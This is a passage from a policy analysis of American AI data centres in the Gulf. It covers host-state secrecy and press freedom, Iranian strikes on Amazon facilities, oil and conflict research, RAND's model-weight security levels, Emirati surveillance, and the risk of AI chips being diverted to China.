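| War and security | Strikes on Amazon's data centres; plans to spread out the Abu Dhabi campus | Iran's attacks themselves; Reuters, citing unnamed sources |

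Most of the unflattering information came from foreign news outlets. The New York Times reported on G42's Chinese links in 2023, Reuters on the change of plan for the campus, and Bloomberg on a possible sale of G42. Emirati newspapers have reported useful facts about costs and construction, usually from officials or the companies. This fits the prediction, but the evidence is only a few stories, and large outlets like these also break a lot of news about American data centres.

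There is also no public case of citizens forcing a Gulf government to publish a customer list or a full account of costs. Rentier theory predicts this, but fear could also explain it.

### Secrecy in the United States

Developers of American data centres are secretive as well. They commonly ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements before they reveal who is behind a project. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, officials treated the water use of Google's data centres as a trade secret. When The Oregonian newspaper asked for the figures in 2021, the city went to court to avoid releasing them, then gave in after 13 months. Google's site had used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's water.

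In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, used aerial photographs to count 35 gas turbines at the original Colossus site in Memphis, whose owner had applied for a permit for 15. Local residents and civil rights groups took up the issue publicly.

Both companies would probably have preferred to say nothing, as their Gulf counterparts do. But unlike in the Gulf, a newspaper had a legal right to ask for records in Oregon, and a campaign group could photograph a site in Tennessee and publish the pictures. These routes are slow and incomplete, and neither would have revealed what model was running on the machines.

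Washington is responsible for some of the secrecy about the Gulf. American law generally keeps export licence information confidential, and the Commerce Department withheld the conditions of the November 2025 approvals. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, urges the department to publish its security and reporting requirements so that companies know what they have to do. He supports the deals, so his request is not an attempt to block them. Just Security asked in 2025 what rights the United States would keep over how the chips were used and what penalties it could impose, but the answers still aren't public.

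Secrecy about rents, customer names, chip counts and licence terms is poor evidence about Gulf politics, because American companies and officials keep the same things secret at home. Secrecy about water use, power contracts with public utilities, building permits and workplace injuries would be better evidence, because Americans can often get at least part of that information through public records, even when the company objects.

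### Press freedom and the risk of speaking out

Reporters Without Borders' 2025 press freedom index ranked Saudi Arabia 162nd out of 180 countries, the UAE 164th and the United States 57th. Qatar ranked 79th, although it depends more on oil and gas revenue than Saudi Arabia does. Egypt, with far less oil per person, ranked 170th. These rankings show that oil dependence is a poor way to predict which of the Gulf hosts will be more open. They don't disprove the finding that oil wealth tends to reduce press freedom, because that finding was an average across many countries.

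The laws of all three countries give journalists and technicians reason to be careful. The UAE's 2021 law on rumours and cybercrime sets a minimum prison sentence of one year for spreading false news online, or news that contradicts official announcements, and two years during a crisis or emergency. If the government denied that a strike had damaged a cluster, an engineer who posted otherwise could be at risk even if the post was accurate. Saudi Arabia's 2007 cybercrime law allows up to five years for online material that harms "public order", a term prosecutors can interpret broadly. Qatar also penalises false news, though a 2022 law gives people a right to request official information.

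California's SB 53 protects only those employees of a developer whose work involves managing serious risks, and only if they take their concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. It might cover an OpenAI safety researcher, but it would not cover a G42 technician or a contractor's electrician in Abu Dhabi, where a foreign worker who lost the job could also lose the right to stay.

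Host politics adds most to the industry's ordinary secrecy by raising the risk to employees who disclose information. An employee who breaks a company's confidentiality agreement can lose money inside or outside the Gulf, but in the Gulf may also risk arrest. Laws that criminalize disclosure fit the model of a ruler who wants private reports about his officials but fears public ones.

### Can outsiders make a rentier state more open?

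The oil and mining industries have some experience with disclosure driven mainly by foreign pressure. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) began in 2003. Originally, companies published what they had paid a government, the government published what it had received, and an independent firm looked for differences. A committee of officials, companies and civic groups supervised the work. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar have not taken part as reporting countries.

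In *Energy Governance, Transnational Rules, and the Resource Curse*, Sovacool, Walter and colleagues (2016) studied the first 16 countries to meet the standard of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI). On most measures of governance and development, these countries did no better after joining than before, and no better than countries outside the scheme. This doesn't prove that disclosure is useless, because corruption and economic growth depend on many other things, and governments with serious problems may have had more reason to join.

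A government can publish figures and still restrict the people who might use them, as Azerbaijan did. In 2009 it became the first country to meet the standard of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), but the government later made it much harder for independent groups to operate. The EITI suspended Azerbaijan in March 2017, and the country withdrew. The United States stopped taking part as a reporting country the same year, partly because its own laws protected company information, so resistance to disclosure isn't confined to rentier states.

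A field experiment in Mozambique suggests that it matters who receives information. *Does Information Break the Political Resource Curse?* (Armand, Coutts and colleagues, 2020) studied 206 communities after a large discovery of natural gas. Where the researchers told only local leaders about the discovery and the money it might bring, those leaders became more likely to take benefits for themselves. Where they also told ordinary residents, the residents became more active in local affairs and violence fell. The Gulf is much richer and more tightly policed than rural Mozambique, but the result suggests a risk in keeping monitoring reports confidential. If the data goes only to G42's owners and American officials, both could become better informed without the public gaining any more control.

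Foreign governments can also require their own companies to disclose information without the host's consent. The EU and Canada make oil and mining companies publish what they pay governments abroad. Rauter (2020), in *The Effect of Mandatory Extraction Payment Disclosures on Corporate Payment and Investment Policies Abroad*, compared companies covered by such rules with competitors that weren't. The covered companies paid host governments more and invested less. Disclosure therefore changed companies' behavior even where local people had little power, but it also put the covered companies at a disadvantage.

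A similar rule for AI could require American developers to report their foreign training sites, the power and water those sites use, and any serious incidents. It would probably improve safety checks, because regulators and researchers in the United States could act on the information. It would do less for accountability inside the Gulf while residents couldn't safely discuss the disclosures.

### The disclosures that would settle the matter

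The most useful documents on who has authority over training would be the security conditions attached to G42's and Humain's chips and the operating contract for Stargate UAE. The contract should show who may enter the server rooms, who holds the keys to the model weights, and whether OpenAI can stop work without the owner's permission or a financial penalty. The parties could publish these terms without the details that would help an attacker. An outside evaluator could test whether the terms worked by requesting a halt at an unannounced time and publishing how long it took.

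Each site could publish its yearly power and water use, its injury record, and a log of serious incidents with the dates when the operator discovered and disclosed them. It would count against the rentier prediction if a Gulf newspaper requested this information, received it and reported a failure without anyone being arrested, but not if the operator published it because a stock exchange in New York required it.

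OpenAI could allow the fairest comparison by publishing the same figures for Abu Dhabi and one of its Texas sites. If it withheld both sets, the most likely reason would be the industry's usual secrecy. The secrecy would come from the host if OpenAI released the Texas figures but its Emirati partners refused to release those for Abu Dhabi.

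## Whether the clusters can be protected from attack, theft and diversion

Some failures at a Gulf data centre become public even if the host or the operator would rather hide them. On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the UAE that belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Another drone landed near an AWS building in Bahrain and damaged it. A stolen model or a secret Chinese customer would be much harder to detect, so there is less evidence on theft and diversion than on attack.

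### Amazon's losses in Bahrain and the UAE

The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage, according to the AWS statement in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). A drone can therefore ruin servers without hitting them directly. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) quotes the company's warning that recovery would be "prolonged".

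Cloud companies guard against accidents by dividing each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centres with separate power and network connections. AWS has three in the UAE. If one fails, customers who keep copies in another can carry on. This works best when failures are unrelated, but an attacker can hit several zones at once.

Just Security reported that Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again after a ceasefire collapsed in July. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed the company's main hub there with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) traces that claim to media linked to the Iranian state. On 15 September, AWS told customers it could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its three Emirati zones, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility,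 one UAE data zone* (2026). Customers who had stored data only in that Emirati zone had lost it.

In *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, Haranas (2026) attributes the losses to the March drones. But AWS reported damage to only one Bahrain facility in March, so the July missiles may have caused some of the losses there. Most customers had already resumed work in other regions using backups or data they could still copy. AWS was replacing equipment and gave no date for reopening.

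Oil sites have faced similar attacks. CSIS cites the 2019 drone strikes on two Saudi Aramco processing plants, which disrupted nearly half of the kingdom's oil production. Aramco restored its output within weeks, and the oil underground was unharmed. An AI developer can similarly protect a model by keeping copies of its weights in other countries, but replacing tens of thousands of chips could take many months when every developer wants more.

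An attacker could also cut a cluster's internet connections. In 2024, damage to four undersea cables in the Red Sea disrupted about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Many suspected the Houthis, a Yemeni movement, but they denied responsibility. Similar damage would hardly affect a training run inside one cluster, but it would seriously hamper G42's plan to sell AI services to much of the world.

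Some customers began to look elsewhere after the March strikes. AGSI reports that within a couple of weeks, Indian data-centre companies received enquiries for up to 500 MW of capacity, some from clients in the Gulf. These enquiries may not lead to contracts, but they amount to up to two and a half times the capacity of Stargate UAE's first phase.

### The threat to Stargate UAE and the new design

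In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that purported to show where Stargate UAE was being built. The caption read "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project later confirmed to Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked during the war. No strike on Stargate UAE itself is on the public record.

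Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks. By September they were likely to replace most of the single 5 GW campus with a network of sites across the country. They were considering underground halls, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as military data. Other likely measures included drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. The first phase was to go ahead at its existing site, with some protection against air attack.

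All of this comes from six unnamed people, including an American official and a Western diplomat. Reuters could not establish how close the plan was to completion or how it would affect costs and timetables. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it was continuously reviewing the specifics.

Spreading the campus across several sites to survive missile attacks would suit inference better than the largest training runs. Five 1 GW sites could each still train a large model, but none could match the biggest American clusters expected by 2028, so the network would probably be worse for training frontier models than the original campus.

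The new design would also make oversight harder, because inspectors would have more sites to visit and satellites could not see halls inside a mountain. An underground site still has to release its heat above ground, but its owner could make the cooling equipment harder to find or count, and estimates like Epoch AI's would then be less reliable.

Burying the chips doesn't protect their power supply from attack. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that hardening data centers is costly and may not reliably stop sustained swarms of cheap drones. It adds that no agreement with a host state can guarantee the machines' physical safety.

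Marks notes in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that the Gulf states already protect energy and water infrastructure with layered defences, and argues that a 5 GW campus deserves the same. But in a long war the data centres would compete for interceptors with desalination plants, which supply much of the region's drinking water. A government that had to choose would have good reason to protect the water first.

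Insurance gives a rough idea of the cost. Cover for the $30 billion Stargate UAE cluster would cost $150 million a year at the rate Just Security's analysts assumed, 0.5 per cent of the investment annually. A Saudi site of the same size would save about as much from cheap electricity, using the less favourable estimate of cooling needs. Insurance also would not replace lost computing time.

### Oil, revolution and American bases

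One explanation of the danger comes from Colgan's (2010) *Oil and Revolutionary Governments*, which examines why oil exporters get into more military disputes than other countries. He defines a petrostate as a country whose net oil exports bring in at least 10 per cent of its GDP. Petrostates were somewhat more likely than other states to be the target of a dispute, but they differed more in how often they started one.

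In Colgan's explanation, the effect of oil on war depends on who governs. Oil money lets a leader buy support at home, so a failed war is less likely to cost him his job. It also pays for weapons. But war can interrupt oil sales and endanger foreign investments. A cautious ruler will give more weight to these risks than a revolutionary leader, who has usually risen by taking risks and using force, and may have removed the people who could restrain him.

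To test this, Colgan collected data on 170 countries from 1945 to 2001, a total of 6,407 yearly observations. He classed a government as revolutionary if its leader came to power through force or mass protest and then transformed the country's institutions. The outcome was the number of militarised disputes that a country started in a year, which could range from a threat to a full war. In simplified form, the model is:

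log(expected disputes started) = a + b₁·Revolutionary + b₂·Petrostate + b₃·(Revolutionary × Petrostate) + controls

The controls include population, income, democracy, region and the number of neighbouring countries. The coefficient b₃ measures whether oil and revolution together do more than each would separately. The table gives the estimated number of disputes that an otherwise typical state would start each year.

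| Type of government | Not a petrostate | Petrostate |
|---|---|---|
| Not revolutionary | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Revolutionary | 0.16 | 0.39 |

The bottom right figure is three times the value of about 0.13 that we would expect if the effects of oil and revolution multiplied. The extra effect also held when Colgan compared each country only with itself over time, whereas Ross's result on oil and democracy did not.

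The theory's weak point is its small number of cases, since only 125 yearly observations combine oil with a revolutionary government. Colgan also acknowledges that the evidence is strongest in the Middle East. Orttung, in *Does oil lead to international conflict*, points out that the theory fits Iran, Iraq and Libya but not Russia, which was fairly peaceful abroad in the 1990s under a government that Colgan counts as revolutionary. Colgan replies that Russia's revolution spread power instead of concentrating it.

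On this evidence, oil gives no reason to expect the host states to start wars. Colgan's *Petro-Aggression* (2013) cites Saudi Arabia as a petrostate with relatively peaceful foreign relations. Hagerdal (2021) likewise describes Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Kuwait as conservative powers that have started few disputes. That description is a little generous, since Saudi Arabia and the UAE intervened in Yemen's civil war in 2015. Colgan's data end long before that intervention.

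Iran fits Colgan's theory better. It has had a revolutionary government since 1979, and its oil income has helped pay for its armed forces. But the theory is about how often such governments start disputes, and in this case the United States and Israel struck first. The theory may help explain decades of hostility and Iran's stock of missiles, but it does little to explain why Iranian drones hit an Amazon building in Bahrain in March 2026.

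The presence of American forces explains the choice of targets much better. Iran fired on neighbours that hosted them, and the Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that, according to Iranian state media, the Bahrain strike was meant to identify the role of data centres in military and intelligence work. The American armed forces use AWS, including to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but nobody has shown that they used the buildings Iran hit.

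Iran probably chose data centres for their American connection more than for their owners' oil wealth. It did much damage in Bahrain, which has far less oil than its neighbours but hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet. However, Iran's own explanation may be partly propaganda, and a cloud facility is also an easy target.

This weakens the hope that AI will act as insurance for the Gulf. American data centres may give Washington a reason to defend the host country, but they also make it a more attractive target for Washington's enemies. Brookings sees a risk for the United States too, which could be drawn into new commitments to protect clusters that are slow to replace.

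The price of oil might affect how aggressive Iran is, but studies of petrostates disagree about the direction. Hendrix (2017), in *Oil prices and interstate conflict*, found that petrostates became involved in significantly more disputes when prices were high. Blankenship, Hasan and colleagues (2024) found that they started fewer disputes when prices were high. In their estimates, the yearly rate fell from 0.025 disputes per petrostate to 0.012 as the price rose from one standard deviation below its average to one above. Given this disagreement, the oil price is not a reliable way to forecast the risk to a data centre.

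In the host states, oil income does not clearly make an attack more likely, and it pays for interceptors, bunkers and spare sites that a poorer country could not afford. But the UAE is close to Iran however much it spends, and Norway could offer more safety from Iranian drones without spending anything on air defence because it is much farther away.

### Why it matters who controls the building

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte. The whole model is then one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. If the operator allows no more than one megabyte a second to leave the building over the network, sending it out would take:

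1,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 1 million seconds ≈ 12 days

Twelve days gives security staff a fair chance of noticing. The limit is useless, however, if somebody can walk out with the drive.

Encrypting the weights helps, but the chips can only compute with decrypted weights, so the key or the decrypted weights must be in the machine while the model runs. Some chips keep data encrypted until it is inside the processor, which makes theft considerably harder, but researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated several protections of this kind.

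Whoever controls a building can decide who cleans, repairs and guards it. A host could tamper with equipment before it was installed or send in its own technicians during an emergency. It might also use the law instead of theft. Brookings notes that governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate, and that this is a concern even in allied countries.

Developers also need to protect their insights about how to build better models. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that these are harder to contain than finished weights because they exist in code, documents and conversations. A site used for training would expose more of them than one that only answers users' questions, which is another reason to distinguish between the two when deciding what to place abroad.

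### RAND's security levels on an Emirati site

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report that many developers now use as a reference, sets out five levels of protection. Each level is defined by the kind of attacker a developer should be able to stop. The last column below is an inference about a building that G42 owns but OpenAI and Oracle operate, as they are due to at Stargate UAE.

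| Level | Attackers it should stop | Could the site reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Yes |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Yes |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Probably, if the developer vets everyone who enters the server rooms |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Perhaps against other countries; doubtful against the host |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Not against the host, unless it gave up control of access to the building |

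The lower levels involve familiar precautions, such as strong passwords, prompt software updates and limits on who can read the weights. Level 3 is much more demanding. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes it as defence against insider threats as well as cybercrime syndicates. At Stargate UAE, an insider could be an Oracle engineer or a G42 electrician with a key to the plant room. A developer can reduce that risk by keeping the weights on a few closely monitored machines and letting only its own vetted staff near those machines.

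According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Level 5 is meant to withstand an opponent with the resources of a state and skills years ahead of public research. The standard usually assumes that the attacker has to get in from outside, but the UAE's national security adviser chairs the company that owns the building. Although the UAE is probably not among the world's most capable hacking powers, access to the site could make up for a good deal of missing skill.

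RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that companies could build level 5 sites for inference today with proven technology. The design uses purpose-built machines and links that carry data in only one direction. It also restricts physical access, keeps the software fixed and limits outside connections. RAND recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A site serving every Emirati ministry and business would be hard to run under those restrictions.

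An American developer could get closest to the higher security levels by treating the server rooms rather like an embassy. Its own guards would control the doors, the encryption keys would stay in the United States, and the machines would erase them if anybody opened the cabinets. The host would have to promise to stay out, even in a crisis. It would have a reason to keep that promise, because breaking it would probably end the supply of American chips. But security would still depend on the promise, whereas the Emirati state would have no lawful control over a building in Texas.

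A simpler precaution is to keep the most valuable models out of the Gulf. A developer could run its widely available models in Abu Dhabi and keep unreleased ones, along with the code for training them, in the United States. A theft in Abu Dhabi would then do the developer less harm, but this arrangement would rule out the frontier training that some Gulf leaders want.

### The Emirati record on surveillance

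The UAE's past behaviour makes the question a practical one. In 2019 Reuters reported on Project Raven, in which former American intelligence staff helped the UAE hack the phones and computers of activists, foreign officials and some Americans. Three participants agreed in 2021 to pay about $1.7 million to settle US criminal charges. The case shows that a rich state can hire skills it has not developed at home.

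Later in 2019, the New York Times reported that the Emirati government was using a popular messaging app, ToTok, to track users' conversations and movements. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. A co-creator denied that it was a spying tool. The Associated Press found that G42 was the sole registered shareholder of the company behind the app. It also found that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had earlier run a subsidiary of DarkMatter, the Emirati company that took over Project Raven.

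The UAE openly uses AI for domestic surveillance. CSIS describes two police systems, Falcon Eye in Abu Dhabi and Oyoon in Dubai, that use AI to analyse images from thousands of cameras for both traffic enforcement and national security. CSIS worries that these systems could further restrict free expression in a state that punishes dissent severely.

These cases show that Emirati agencies have had the motive and the means to collect other people's data, including Americans' data, and that a company linked to G42 was involved at least once. None of them involved stealing a model from an American partner. Stealing one from OpenAI would be much riskier, because the UAE depends on American developers for the models. Users' records may be at greater risk than the weights. An Emirati security agency might want to know what a journalist had asked a chatbot, and it could seek that information through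 a secret order.

G42 has denied links to the Chinese government, and it answered American concerns by removing Chinese equipment and accepting Microsoft's terms on responsible use. The system it announced in 2026 for tracking chips and checking users would help against diversion but would be less useful against theft, because someone can copy a model without moving the chip it runs on.

More specific promises are hard to find. After the May 2025 deals, the Trump administration said the contracts contained "robust US security standards", but CEPA, a Washington think tank, found the details sparse. War on the Rocks proposed that future agreements should tie model weights to secure hardware, monitor how chips are used, and include "snapback" clauses that withdraw privileges after a violation. Nothing public shows that the Emirati or Saudi agreements contain all of these terms. Just Security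 argues that the July 2026 rule made weights harder to protect by reducing the US government's visibility and legal authority in the UAE.

Oil income can pay for good locks, well-trained guards and expensive equipment, but it has also paid for hackers and surveillance cameras. The host state's possession of the building matters more than either, and any host would have that, with or without oil. In the Gulf, weak courts and a controlled press add to the danger because they make it less likely that anyone would expose an abuse. Rentier theory attributes some of that weakness to oil, but monarchy may explain it just as well.

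### Have chips or computing reached China through the Gulf?

Diversion can mean moving the chips to China or letting a Chinese company use them where they are. There is little public evidence of either in the Gulf. In January 2025 Reuters reported, citing one unnamed source, that organised smuggling of AI chips to China had been traced to Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. The report did not link the Emirati cases to G42, and the chips are at least as likely to have passed through small traders in Dubai. The earlier intelligence that technology from G42 had reached Huawei is more serious, but there is no public report that the technology included advanced American AI chips.

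American officials have been confident that the large sites are safe. David Sacks said in June 2025 that people imagined chips leaving in a briefcase, when the actual products were racks that stood eight feet tall and weighed two tons. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), BIS later cited Emirati commitments to protect American technology from diversion or misuse when it eased the export rules. No American agency has publicly identified a diverted chip from a G42 or Humain cluster, but nor has any published an audit that would let outsiders judge how hard it looked.

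Sacks is right about the newest equipment. If each GB300 chip is equivalent to two or three H100s, the first phase of Stargate UAE would fill roughly 1,200 to 1,800 racks of 72 chips. BIS keeps one export control officer in the UAE, who could count those racks in a day or two. Older chips are easier to move, and Brookings notes that standalone H100s and H200s are portable enough to smuggle.

Counting racks would not show the officer who was logged in to them. The officer would also need customer records and usage data, and would have to recognise a Chinese company behind an innocuous name. Counting would take longer if the campus were spread across the Emirates. In 2025, CEPA described the enforcement agency as understaffed, underfunded and poorly equipped, and the agency had far fewer Gulf chips to monitor then.

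The best-documented problems are in Southeast Asia. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that probably contained Nvidia chips, and its government said servers worth about $390 million had gone on to Malaysia. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed, a company under investigation for its Chinese connections, made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have ended up in China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China by all routes in 2024, though the range of its estimate was very wide. It also noted that a single American export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia.

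In November 2026, BIS named five countries as presenting a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, none of them in the Gulf. This is only limited evidence that the Gulf states don't pose such a risk. BIS was adding the five countries to its licence requirements, which already covered Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The UAE's omission is more informative, but BIS had upgraded the country only four months earlier, and reversing that decision would have been embarrassing.

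The buyers also differ between the two regions. In Southeast Asia, many private companies buy and rent out chips, and some of these companies are new and have owners who are hard to trace. If BIS punishes one, its owners can start another. The Gulf has a handful of large state-linked buyers with valuable reputations and a continuing need for American hardware, which should make casual smuggling rarer. But these buyers also have the political power to protect a customer they want to keep. An Emirati official who wanted to act against a suspicious tenant might have to challenge the national security adviser, rather than an ordinary company as a Malaysian regulator could.

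Money alone gives Abu Dhabi little reason to cheat. Suppose G42 secretly rented a tenth of the first phase, about 25,000 H100-equivalents, to a Chinese developer at $2 an hour for each:

25,000 × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $440 million a year

That would be a large sum for a private cloud company, but it is little more than 1 per cent of the average annual budget surplus that the International Monetary Fund expected for the UAE before the war, and G42 could lose its supply of chips if the deal were discovered. A decision to admit the customer would more likely be political than financial, perhaps as a favour to Beijing or as a precaution in case the United States proves unreliable.

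Oil income therefore lowers the temptation to divert computing for profit, at least while oil prices are high. It does much less to discourage diversion for political reasons, and may even make it easier by letting a ruler absorb the losses from breaking an agreement. A smaller operator in Johor or Jakarta might break the rules because it needs the money. Abu Dhabi can afford to forgo that income, so its compliance depends mostly on what its rulers want from Washington and Beijing.
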